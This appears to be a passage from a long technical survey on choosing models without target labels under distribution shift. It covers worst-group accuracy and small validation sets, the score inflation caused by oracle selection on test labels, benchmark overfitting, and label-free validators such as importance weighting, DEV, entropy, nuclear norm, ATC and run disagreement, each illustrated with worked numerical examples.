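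Some methods still improve on ERM. CRT, which trains a network normally and then retrains its classifier on class-balanced data, averages 66.1%. DFR, which retrains the last layer on held-out data, averages 66.2%. Nearly all of DFR's advantage comes from CheXpert (34.1 points), Waterbirds (19.9), CelebA (16.1) and CXRMultisite, another X-ray dataset (10.7). On the other eight datasets, it averages 0.6 points below ERM. Its Waterbirds gain may also come partly from the balanced held-out images.

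Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their main type of shift. Balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where a feature was misleadingly correlated with the class and by 11.9 points where one class was rare. It made no difference where some attributes were rare, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training. That last case is the closest to a new domain, so the gains from balancing may not carry over to domain generalization.

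A model with higher worst-group accuracy can also be worse in ways that the score doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues found that such models tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model that finds 60 of them and raises 45 false alarms has a worst-class accuracy of 60% and a precision of 57%. A model that finds 85 and raises 135 false alarms has a worst-class accuracy of 85% but a precision of only 39%. Which model a clinic should prefer depends on how harmful false alarms are.

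Another way to select models without group labels is to guess the groups. A deliberately biased model makes mistakes on examples where its shortcut fails, and two models that rely on different features disagree on such examples. Accuracy on these validation examples could then stand in for worst-group accuracy. JTT's error sets suggest how rough this estimate might be. They contain between 67% and 97% of the worst group's training examples, but that group makes up only 19.1% of the error set on Waterbirds, 9.4% on CelebA and 2.2% on MultiNLI. If the validation error set had the same mixture, a 20-point improvement on the worst MultiNLI group would raise the score by less than half a point. The biased model also has hyperparameters, such as T, and nobody can check those against the real groups without labels.

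### How many labels are enough?

The usual defence of validation labels is that a small set is affordable. The standard validation sets are between two and ten times smaller than the training sets, and Liu and colleagues reduced two of them further to see how few labels JTT needs:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
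| 1/5 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| 1/10 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| 1/20 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

One-tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, of which only about 13 would be waterbirds on land. One-twentieth of the CelebA set is 993 photographs, with about nine blond men. Samples this small can be enough to choose good settings for JTT because worst-group accuracy varies so much between settings that even a rough measurement is enough to distinguish a model with 62% from one with 87%.

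Telling two good models apart is much harder. If a model is right on 80% of a group with 50 validation examples, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057,

or 5.7 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Comparing two models on the same 50 examples removes some of this noise, because only the examples on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If these are a fraction d of the group and the true difference is δ, the standard error of the difference is √((d − δ²)/n). For d = 10%, δ = 3 points and n = 50, it is 4.5 points, larger than the difference itself. A 3-point lead amounts to one and a half images.

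For a 3-point difference in worst-group accuracy to be twice its standard error, the validation set would need about 440 examples from that group. In CelebA, getting that many would require labelling around 52,000 randomly chosen photographs, or about 7,700 if annotators label only photographs of blond people. A smaller set can help rule out very bad settings but cannot identify the best of several good ones.

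Annotators also have to know which groups to look for. A hospital that labels its X-rays by age and sex will not discover from those labels that its model relies on chest tubes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the groups can be difficult in practice, and ask whether such methods would still work with wrongly specified groups.

The same group labels might be more useful for training than for tuning. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of finished networks on held-out data without the misleading correlation. The features that ERM had learned were highly competitive with those from specialised methods, and the quality of the features depended strongly on architecture and pretraining. For a two-class problem, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has about 4,000 of the network's 23 million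 parameters, so retraining it should take far fewer labelled examples than training the whole network. Group subsampling reached its 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by fine-tuning an entire network on 56 images per group, although Idrissi and colleagues tuned it with the full validation set. CRT needs no group labels, but it can correct only an imbalance between classes.

A fair baseline for JTT would therefore be an ERM model whose last layer is retrained on part of JTT's labelled validation set. Both methods would then have the same labels, and each could use them in the way that suits it best. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the features on one part of the training data and the classifier on another. This method should be easier to tune than JTT because its only extra hyperparameter is the fraction of the data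 in each part. Nguyen reports that it compares favourably with group DRO and JTT, including when only the validation set has group labels.

In group DRO, a robustness parameter η controls how far the group weights may move from equal weights, and researchers usually try several values and keep the best. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) instead learn η by minimising the loss on the worst validation group. The same optimisation also adjusts the network's feature extractor, so only the final classifier learns from the training set alone. This avoids a grid search, but it uses the group-labelled validation examples as training data.

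### A noisy selection criterion

Taking the minimum makes the noise worse as the number of groups grows. Suppose a model is right on exactly 80% of every group, and each group has 50 validation examples. With four groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 74%. With 400 groups, it would average about 62%, and chance alone would determine which group scored lowest. A rule that maximises this score mostly favours models whose lowest measured accuracy happened to be higher by chance.

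Stylized Meta-Album has this many groups. Each of its datasets combines 20 classes of objects, plants, animals, actions or textures with 20 visual styles, which gives 400 groups. Mussard and colleagues propose selecting by average accuracy on the M worst groups instead of accuracy on the single worst group, and report that this improves final worst-group accuracy when there are many groups. Averaging over five groups would reduce a standard error of 5.7 points to about 2.5 if the five were fixed in advance. Choosing them by their measured accuracy still biases the score downwards, though less than taking the minimum does. Waterbirds has only four groups, so M could be at most four, which would average over all of them.

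With very little data, tuning for the average over all examples can give better worst-group results than tuning for the worst-group score. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) simulated a regression problem in which different settings minimise the total loss and the worst-group loss. They tuned several multi-group learning algorithms both ways, with 20 runs each. With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group reduced the worst-group loss. With 260 points it was unreliable, and for one randomised algorithm, Sleeping Expert, it led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the total loss. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning for the metric that matters when there is enough validation data, and say the total loss is often more reliable when there is not.

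This advice comes from small simulations, and following it on Waterbirds or CelebA would have lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24 or 40 points, respectively. The two results are compatible because selecting by average accuracy introduces a consistent bias, while the error in selecting by worst-group accuracy is random. On the image datasets, the bias is so large that selecting with even a handful of labelled examples works better. When all the candidates handle the rare groups reasonably well, the random error can easily be larger than the bias.

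Worst-class accuracy lies between them. The full CelebA validation set has about 180 blond men and 3,060 blond people, so the standard error is about 3 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.6 for worst-class accuracy. If a new setting raises accuracy by 3 points for all blond people, the gain will be clear in worst-class accuracy but may not be in worst-group accuracy. If it raises accuracy by 10 points for blond men only, the gain is much more likely to be visible in worst-group accuracy than in worst-class accuracy.

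More validation examples reduce the random error only if they represent the group well. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that a small group's training examples may not reflect the group's full variety. They changed how the standard benchmarks divide minority examples between training and testing, and report that existing robust methods then failed consistently. Their method trains against small changes to each example's features and allows larger changes for smaller groups, in proportion to 1/√n for a group of n training examples. On Waterbirds, the changes for the 56 waterbirds on land can be about eight times as large as those for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The overall scale of the changes is another hyperparameter, and a validation set that lacks the same kinds of minority examples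 as the training set cannot be used to determine how large it should be.

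## Audits of how published results were tuned

Researchers who tune with group labels usually disclose it, so readers can take it into account. Tuning on target labels is harder to notice, because a paper can describe a method fully without mentioning how its authors chose the learning rate or the checkpoint. To find out, someone has to compare papers, read the released code or rerun the methods.

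Alongside DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of research on domain generalization and collected the published results of more than thirty algorithms. Some of these works choose hyperparameters by poorly studied heuristics, and others give no selection rule. When a paper states no rule, readers can't tell whether its hyperparameters were tuned on the test data.

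Released code is better evidence than the paper's description. If a training script measures accuracy on the target test set after every epoch and reports the highest value, it selects the checkpoint with target labels, whatever the paper claims. This is hard to avoid when a benchmark has no validation set with the same shift as its test set. Researchers can then check whether a method handles the shift only by using the test set, so they are likely to look at it during development.

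A lower score when someone else runs the method is more ambiguous. RSC, for example, scored below its published PACS result in DomainBed, even with the oracle. Using the oracle to choose the stopping epoch as well might have narrowed the gap, but so might a better implementation.

### A better choice and an inflated score

Tuning on target labels can raise a published score by finding a model that is better on the target. It can also inflate the score if the researcher uses the same examples to choose the model and to report its accuracy.

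The inflation is easiest to see when there is nothing to choose. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true target accuracy of 80%, and each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is about what 1,600 test images give. The probability that all 20 errors are below x is Φ(x)²⁰, so the expected value of the largest error is

∫ x · 20 · φ(x) · Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87,

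where φ is the normal density and Φ its distribution function. The best of the 20 scores will therefore average about 81.9%, although no candidate is better than 80%. The overstatement is 0.6 points with two candidates, 1.2 with five, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

When the candidates do differ, both effects occur at once. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, the measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ, and m is the expected maximum from the calculation above (1.87 for 20 candidates), then

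- the chosen candidate is truly better than the average candidate by m·τ² / √(τ² + σ²);
- its score overstates its true accuracy by m·σ² / √(τ² + σ²).

For 20 candidates, this gives the following values in percentage points:

| Spread of true accuracies (τ) | Measurement error (σ) | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

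Real candidates are scored on the same test images, so they share part of their sampling error, and that part does not affect which one is chosen. Suppose that, for any two of the 20 equal candidates, exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the 1,600 images. The independent part of each candidate's error is then about 0.56 points, and the inflation falls from 1.9 points to about 1.0.

Selecting a model on one part of the target data and reporting its score on another removes the inflation. DomainBed's oracle does this, so its gap of about two points for ERM comes from better selection. A score from a script that keeps the best test epoch includes both the inflation and the gain from better selection, and a reader cannot separate them.

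### A test set that shaped the methods

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. The VQA-CP benchmark re-splits an older dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A model that has learned to answer from the first few words of the question should then do badly, unlike one that uses the image.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that almost all the published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed for its test set, which researchers also used for model selection. The paper also reports that most of the methods relied on explicit knowledge of how the benchmark's makers had built the split. These methods often inverted the training answers, for example by mostly answering "yes" where "no" had been the common answer.

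Suppose "no" is the correct answer to 80% of the training questions that begin "Is there a" and 20% of the test questions. A model that always answers "no" scores 20% on the test questions. If a method makes the model always answer "yes" instead, it scores 80%, a gain of 60 points without using the image. But it would score 20% on new questions with the training proportions. Similarly, a method that reverses the colour rule it learns in training would score 90% on the hardest domain of Colored MNIST.

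Source validation cannot prevent this kind of leak, because knowledge of the test set is built into the method before any tuning starts. Researchers may also leak it unintentionally. A referee describes the gaming of the benchmark as inadvertent in a summary on NeurIPS's review page for *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020). Even so, a high VQA-CP score from such a method is almost no evidence that it would handle a different shift.

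### Unsupervised domain adaptation

Methods for unsupervised domain adaptation may train on unlabelled target examples, but they should not use target labels, even for model selection. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) checked published papers and their official code. Most of the repositories use the oracle (selection using target labels), whatever validation method the paper mentions, if any.

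With oracle selection, the latest published methods could beat baselines such as DANN by more than 20 points. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives two reasons to doubt this lead. Researchers rarely re-implement the baselines, so they may have tested the older methods only a few times over the years. Without the oracle, every method would also lose accuracy, perhaps by more than the gaps between methods.

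*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) includes a re-run that addresses both doubts. One of its datasets is DomainNet126, a version of DomainNet with 126 classes and four domains, which give 12 source-target pairs. Each result is the average target accuracy of the five runs ranked highest by the selection rule. With the oracle, the averages over the 12 pairs are 50.3% for a model trained only on the source, 57.2% for DANN and 61.6% for MCC, a more recent method. MCC beats DANN on every pair, by 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it has a real advantage here. Its average lead is 4.4 points, much less than 20, though the 20-point figure may come from a different dataset.

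Averaging the five highest-scoring runs also reduces the inflation. With 20 equally good candidates and 1 point of independent noise, the five highest scores overstate true performance by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the single highest.

Selecting models without target labels lowered accuracy far more than the choice between these methods did. Even the best validators (scores that rank models without target labels) tended to pick poor checkpoints, and the adapted models often did worse than models trained without adaptation. For DANN to fall to the level of an unadapted model on DomainNet126, a validator would have to lose 6.9 points on average relative to the oracle. The required loss ranges from 1.4 points (paintings to real images) to 11.2 (sketches to real images). For MCC, the average is 11.3 points. An oracle comparison of the two methods therefore leaves out selection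 without target labels, the step that would most affect a user's result.

### Search ranges and methods refined on the same targets

A researcher can select models strictly by source validation and still benefit from target labels that someone used earlier. Suppose a penalty weight could range from 0.1 to 100,000, and previous experiments showed that values between 1 and 10 work best on PACS sketches. If the next study searches only from 1 to 10 and selects by source validation, even a random choice within that range will do well on sketches. The paper can truthfully report that it used source validation, although most of the tuning relied on target labels.

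Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers can easily use old target results to narrow their hyperparameter search ranges. Researchers have a good reason to narrow them, because DomainBed's full procedure trains 60 models for each combination of method and target. A range can also be changed legitimately, without target results. Yu and colleagues lowered the range of MMD's penalty setting because the training loss would not fall otherwise, which they could see from source data alone.

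Method designs go through the same process over a longer period. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have served as test sets for years, and researchers publish the ideas that do well on them and drop the rest. Suppose 100 published methods are all exactly as good as ERM, and the average score of each has an independent error of half a point. Even if every study selected its models honestly, the best method would appear to beat ERM by about 1.3 points, more than CORAL's lead in DomainBed.

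### Pretraining data and multiple test domains

Pretraining can also give a model information about the target domain. Most networks in these comparisons start from weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and many target domains consist of similar photographs. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing two ways of using a pretrained ResNet-50. Linear probing trains only the last layer and depends mostly on the pretrained features, while fine-tuning updates the whole network and makes more use of the source domains.

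On Office-Home, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS sketches, which look least like ImageNet photographs, linear probing got 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. In most cases, the closer a target was to ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning. With MoCo-v2, which pretrains on ImageNet images without their labels, fine-tuning led on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%.

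Yu and colleagues interpret the advantage of linear probing as a sign that test information leaked through the labelled pretraining, but they also cite theoretical work showing that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features, which would favour linear probing under a strong shift. Whether to call this leakage depends on the purpose of the test. Someone deploying a model should want the strongest pretrained weights available, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, but measuring what a method learns from the source domains requires weights that don't already encode most of what the test measures. This is even harder to measure with CLIP, because there is evidence that its pretraining data include images from the benchmarks' target domains.

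They then measured how much accuracy oracle selection adds, and whether testing each model on several domains reduces that gain. It could, because one setting must then be used for all the targets instead of the best setting for each. For example, suppose setting A scores 72% and 60% on two targets, and setting B scores 68% and 66%. Using A for the first target and B for the second gives an average of 69%, while the best single setting, B, averages 67%.

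The experiment used DomainNet and NICO++. NICO++ has 88,866 photographs in 60 classes, and its six domains are backgrounds or conditions such as grass, water and autumn. Yu and colleagues trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the two groups. The last three columns show the gain, in percentage points, from oracle selection for one, two or three target domains at a time.

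| Target domains | Source validation (%) | One target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real, sketches | 39.94 | +0.82 | +0.57 | +0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 41.64 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28 | +1.26 | +0.84 | +0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 76.71 | +0.49 | +0.23 | +0.10 |

These gains are somewhat inflated because the reported score is the same test accuracy used to choose the setting. The NICO++ domains average about 14,800 images. If the search covered ten equally good settings and, for any two of the models, exactly one was right on 10% of the images, the inflation would be about 0.3 points. Most of the 1.26-point gain is therefore probably real, but inflation might account for more than half of the 0.49-point gain.

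These gains are small compared with the 6.9 points that ERM gained from the oracle on TerraIncognita in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues left TerraIncognita out of their new leaderboards because its results fluctuate so much, so one can learn little from their figures about the cases where target labels help most. Testing on more domains at once also leaves fewer for training, which matters when a dataset has only four.

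They recommend testing each trained model on several domains, and starting from random weights or weights pretrained without labels. Their leaderboards apply these changes to ten methods on five datasets, but still use one target domain at a time for the datasets with only four domains. SWAD, which averages parameters over the course of training, still ranks first. It leads ERM by 3.3 points with either labelled pretraining or MoCo-v2, and by 2.0 with a vision transformer pretrained without labels. This is good evidence that its gain does not depend on ImageNet labels.

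The other changes in rank are less informative. RSC rises from seventh place to second with MoCo-v2, where it beats ERM by 2.2 points, but its lead with the transformer is only 0.2 points. Fishr falls from third to eighth with MoCo-v2 but trails ERM by only 0.3 points. MMD rises five places, partly because its DomainNet score increases from 23.4% to 39.3%, probably due to its new search range. The new leaderboards also use fewer hyperparameter settings and train for longer on DomainNet than the old one, so changes in rank can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

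Yu and colleagues also compared the rankings with the ranking for networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for labelled pretraining and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two kinds of unlabelled pretraining. These results agree with their argument, but with ten methods each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.3.

### Recent practice

Researchers were still selecting on target accuracy in 2025, sometimes openly. In *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapt a trained source model using unlabelled target images and an image generator. For VLCS and TerraIncognita, they take the competing methods' results from an earlier paper and state that these are all best target accuracies. They select their own model without target labels, so the comparison favours the competitors. Their method still scores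 67.8% on TerraIncognita, against 55.4% for the best competitor.

Five of the competitors score below the unadapted source model's 29.2%, even though they were selected on target accuracy. This could not happen if the source model had been among the candidates. "Best target accuracy" can therefore mean the best of only a few candidates, and readers need to know which ones.

Huang and colleagues' main experiments show how much a result can depend on a fixed setting. The method uses the model's own label for a target image if the uncertainty of the prediction is below a threshold, which they set to 0.01 for all datasets. On Office-Home, this gives a target accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method. A threshold of 0.005 gives 86.7%, and 0.001 gives 80.7%, slightly below the competitor. The value they fixed is the best of the three they tested. They may have chosen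 it before seeing any target results, but the published comparison doesn't show whether they did. You et al. (2019) had already described the same pattern.

Most of the 2026 papers discussed in earlier sections base their selection on source data, although the large smartphone study still ranks its finished combinations by target accuracy. These few papers are not a survey of the field, and they would not reveal undisclosed tuning.

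### Why researchers still report oracle results

An oracle result can show that a training method produces a good model even when nobody yet knows how to select that model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results for this purpose, because a method without a selection rule may still help later research. For example, if IRM can produce a better model for reversed colours than ERM can, someone else might find a rule that selects it.

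Honest selection can also be so erratic that it hides differences between methods. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, studied multilingual language models that learn a task from English examples and then perform it in another language. The standard practice was to choose the checkpoint by accuracy on English development data, which is source validation. Published results for multilingual BERT on MLDoc, a document-classification task, differed by as much as 17 points across four papers.

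Keung and colleagues found that English accuracy was often uncorrelated with accuracy in the target language, and sometimes negatively correlated. Target accuracy also varied greatly within and between training runs. They recommend publishing the usual score alongside an oracle score, for which the checkpoint is chosen on the target language's development set. Because that set is separate from the test set, the oracle score should not be inflated in the way described above. The 17-point range shows how little readers can learn from a single source-selected score, but it does not measure the oracle gap, since the four papers may have differed in other ways.

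This is a good argument for reporting both scores, but not the oracle score alone. Oracle selection also favors methods whose target accuracy varies more, while a user without target labels gets something closer to a method's typical result.

### Limiting what test data can reveal

Labelling oracle results prevents unequal comparisons only if readers also know which candidates were available for selection. A useful label would include the number of candidates, whether they included intermediate checkpoints, and whether the same examples were used to select the model and measure its accuracy.

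A query limit, such as DomainBed's 20 per method and target, works within one study but not across a field. If 50 research groups each make 20 queries on the same test set, they make 1,000 in total. With equally good candidates and 1 point of independent noise, the highest of those 1,000 scores would overstate true performance by 3.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the highest of one group's 20.

In the 2020 version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention a reusable holdout, an idea from differential privacy. Whoever keeps the test data adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to each accuracy before releasing it. The researcher can still see large differences between candidates but learns less about the chance errors of this test set. In the example with 20 equal candidates, suppose the noise has a scale of 1 point (a standard deviation of 1.4). The raw test accuracy of the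 candidate with the highest released score then overstates its true accuracy by about 0.9 points instead of 1.9. The released score would be inflated by more than 1.9 points, so the final report needs a fresh draw of noise.

A reusable holdout protects the accuracy estimate, but it still lets researchers select a model using target labels that they wouldn't have in a real deployment. If one candidate is 5 points better on the target, they can usually identify it from the noisy scores.

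To keep target labels from influencing the choice, researchers need test domains that nobody has used during development. Zaveri met this condition by freezing his rule before trying it on new datasets. A forum post, *the true test dataset for a generalised task*, argues that a test set with a new distribution is close to single-use, because repeated tuning turns it into another validation set. It suggests keeping several such sets in reserve and using them sparingly. In a benchmark whose domains are hospitals, the organisers could withhold the labels from a few hospitals, accept one final model per team, and replace those hospitals in the next round.

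## Scores that rank models without target labels

Researchers have proposed many scores that need no target labels as replacements for source accuracy. Some use only labelled source data, so they are available in domain generalization as defined at the start. Others also need unlabelled target inputs, such as scans that a new hospital has already collected. These scores still use target data, so a developer cannot calculate them for a hospital that has not yet sent any scans. Most of the evidence on them comes from domain adaptation, where the candidate models have also trained on target inputs.

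### Scores from source data alone

A model can be well calibrated on the pooled source data and badly calibrated in each domain. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proposes calibration in every source domain as a sign that a model does not rely on shortcuts. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as recalibrating the candidates, discarding those whose source accuracy is below a threshold, and picking the one with the lowest average calibration error across the source domains.

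Colored MNIST shows why choosing a model by its calibration on the source domains could work. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two source domains, but in only 10% of cases in the target. A colour model trained on both sources is 85% confident, which is 5 points too low in the first and 5 points too high in the second. A shape model is 75% confident and is right 75% of the time in both. Choosing by calibration therefore selects the shape model, which scores 75% on the target, while choosing by source accuracy selects the colour model, which scores 10%.

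Choosing the shape model means accepting source accuracy that is 10 points lower, and a threshold of 80% would exclude it. Without any threshold, a model that gives both labels a probability of 50% would also look perfectly calibrated, much like the untrained checkpoints on Office-Home. The rule also detects only shortcuts whose reliability varies among the sources. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of cases in both sources, the colour model would be well calibrated in each. The supporting proof covers linear models with unlimited data, and the paper presents it as motivation, not as a full justification.

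Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, combine validation loss with the discrepancy between the domains' features. They prove that no model can minimise both at once. For example, if half the photos but only a fifth of the sketches show dogs, features that separate dogs from other animals must have different distributions in the two domains. Making the distributions identical would remove some of the information needed to recognise dogs. A selection score that combines loss and discrepancy must therefore weight one against the other, and source data do not determine the right weighting for an unseen target.

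Some evidence also suggests that discrepancy is a poor guide to target error, even when it is measured on the target itself. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 ERM models on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. Two versions of the divergence between source and target features had rank correlations of only about 0.15 with target error, compared with 0.71 for source validation error. A simple classifier can often tell source features from target features even when the model's own decision boundary works for both. Adding source error to one version of the divergence gave a correlation of 0.136. Adding λ, the joint error in Ben-David et al.'s bound, raised it to 0.496, but calculating λ requires target labels.

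The same study tested measures that need no target inputs. The entropy of a model's source predictions, which measures how unsure the model is, had a correlation of 0.60 with target error. The path norm, a measure of the size of the network's weights, had a correlation of 0.39. Combining source entropy with source error in one formula for all datasets gave 0.71, no better than source error alone, so source entropy mostly repeats the information in source error.

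Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization*, change the validation data instead of the score. They generate validation examples with Mixup, so a blend of 70% dog photo and 30% horse painting gets the label "70% dog, 30% horse". They intend these examples to be closer to the target than ordinary source images are, and report large improvements from their training and selection techniques together. But without target data, the claim that the examples are closer rests on an assumption about the target. Blends of photos and paintings may differ from both sources and still be no closer to a target of sketches. The balanced validation set of Li and colleagues is meant only to break a misleading correlation that already varies among the sources.

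### Reweighting source errors with target inputs

Importance-weighted validation keeps the source labels but gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and the target, the score is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Suppose 80% of source photos and 20% of target photos show indoor scenes. Indoor photos get a weight of 0.25 and outdoor photos a weight of 4. Model A has an error of 5% indoors and 30% outdoors, while model B has 10% and 15%. In ordinary source validation, A has an error of 10% and B has 11%, so A ranks first. With the weights, the errors become 25% and 14%, which are the true target errors, and B ranks first.

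This works only if an input has the same label probabilities in both domains, an assumption called covariate shift. Colored MNIST violates it. With the 10% domain as the target, the exact weights are 0.44 for images whose colour and shape suggest the same label and 2.15 for the rest. The weighted estimate of accuracy is 74% for the colour model and 53% for the shape model, but their true accuracies on the target are 10% and 75%. Weighting would select the wrong model even with perfect knowledge of the target inputs, because the inputs alone do not show that the relationship between colour and label has reversed.

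The weights also become unstable when the source and target barely overlap. Suppose 1,995 of 2,000 validation images have a weight of 0.25 and the other five have a weight of 300. The average weight is still about 1, as it should be, but the five images carry 75% of the total weight. Misclassifying one more of them raises the estimated error by 15 percentage points. If some kinds of target image never occur in the sources, no weighting of source images can represent them.

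You and colleagues try to increase the overlap by comparing features instead of images. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), has five steps:

1. Run the candidate's feature extractor on the source training images, the source validation images and the target images.
2. Train a small classifier on these features to tell source training images from target images. M(x) is the probability it assigns to "source".
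3. Give each source validation image the weight w = (n_source / n_target) · (1 − M(x)) / M(x), where the two n's are the numbers of images used in step 2.
4. Multiply each validation loss by its weight to get L, and calculate mean(L) + η · (mean(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(L, w) / Var(w).
5. Repeat this for every candidate and choose the one with the lowest result.

The correction in step 4 uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If they average 1.2 in the validation sample, the sample happens to contain too many highly weighted images. Such images usually have larger weighted losses, so η is negative and the correction lowers the estimate.

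DEV nearly matched oracle selection in the original tests. On VisDA, it selected a model with 72.4% target accuracy, compared with 66.4% for source validation and 72.6% for the oracle. DEV without the correction reached 70.2%, and importance weighting based on fixed pretrained features reached 54.7%. On Office-31, a dataset of office objects photographed in three ways, DEV averaged 87.8%, source validation 82.6% and the oracle 88.2%. However, each test used a single adaptation method with a small set of hyperparameter values.

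Working with features also creates a new weakness, because DEV would give a good score to a candidate that has matched target horses to source dogs. The candidate's source and target features overlap well and its source losses may be low, but the same features now have different label probabilities in the two domains.

### Confidence, variety and clusters

Other scores ignore source labels and look only at the candidate's outputs on target inputs. Prediction entropy is the simplest. If a model gives class j a probability of pⱼ, the entropy of that prediction is

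H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

and the rule picks the model with the lowest average over the target images. It assumes that accurate models are confident.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim proposed the nuclear norm as a selection score in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The score is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix P, which has one row per image and one column per class. It is high when predictions are confident and spread over the classes. With two classes, it equals √(s + 2√d), where s is the sum of all squared entries of P and d is the determinant of PᵀP.

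Here are three made-up models on four target images, which show a dog on grass, a dog on a sofa, a cat on grass and a cat on a sofa.

| Model | Probability of "dog" for each image | Accuracy | Average entropy (lower is better) | Nuclear norm (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.40 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.23 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 50% | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| C | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 50% | 0.06 | 2.80 |

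The entropy of A's first prediction is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33, and the average over its four predictions is 0.50. The nuclear norm of A's prediction matrix is √(2.70 + 2√1.31) = 2.23. Entropy ranks A last, although A is the only model that classifies every image correctly. The nuclear norm correctly ranks A above B, which labels every image a dog, but it ranks C highest even though C classifies by background. Entropy also ranks the colour model above the shape model in Colored MNIST, because a prediction with 85% confidence has lower entropy than one with 75%.

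*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes choosing the model with the minimum nuclear norm, which would pick B here. Results for this score are comparable across studies only if they all choose the maximum or all choose the minimum.

Soft neighbourhood density uses features instead of predictions. For each target image i, it computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ to every other target image j and converts these similarities into weights rᵢⱼ that are proportional to exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) and add up to 1. It then averages the entropy −Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ln rᵢⱼ over the images. A high value means that images have many close neighbours, which suggests dense clusters. With 1,000 images in ten equal, tight clusters and a small τ, the score is about ln 99, or 4.6. If the network maps all 1,000 images to the same point, the score rises to ln 999, or 6.9, even though the features are now useless.

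ClassAMI, another score from Musgrave and colleagues, groups the features into clusters and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. A network can still score well if its features and predictions both depend on the background.

### Thresholds and agreement

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy directly. It sets a threshold t so that the share of source validation images with confidence below t equals the model's source error. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target images with confidence above t. For example, if a model classifies eight of ten source images correctly, t might be 0.6, with eight images above it. If the model's confidence on five target images is 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, the estimate is 3/5, or 60%. One then picks the candidate with the highest estimate. Model B from the table would probably get 100%, since its confidence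 is 0.99 on every image.

Another approach is to train each setting twice with different random seeds and measure how often the two runs disagree on target inputs:

disagreement = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)],

where f and g are the two models and the bracket counts as 1 when they predict different classes. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error is at least half the disagreement rate. Two runs that disagree on 20% of the images have an average error of at least 10%. There is no corresponding upper limit, because they can agree and both be wrong.

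Ranking models by how little they disagree can fail when they share a shortcut. On the hardest domain of Colored MNIST, two models that rely on colour agree on every image, and both are wrong on 90% of them. Two models that rely on shape, each misreading a different 5% of the digits, disagree on 10% of the images, so this ranking places the much better pair lower.

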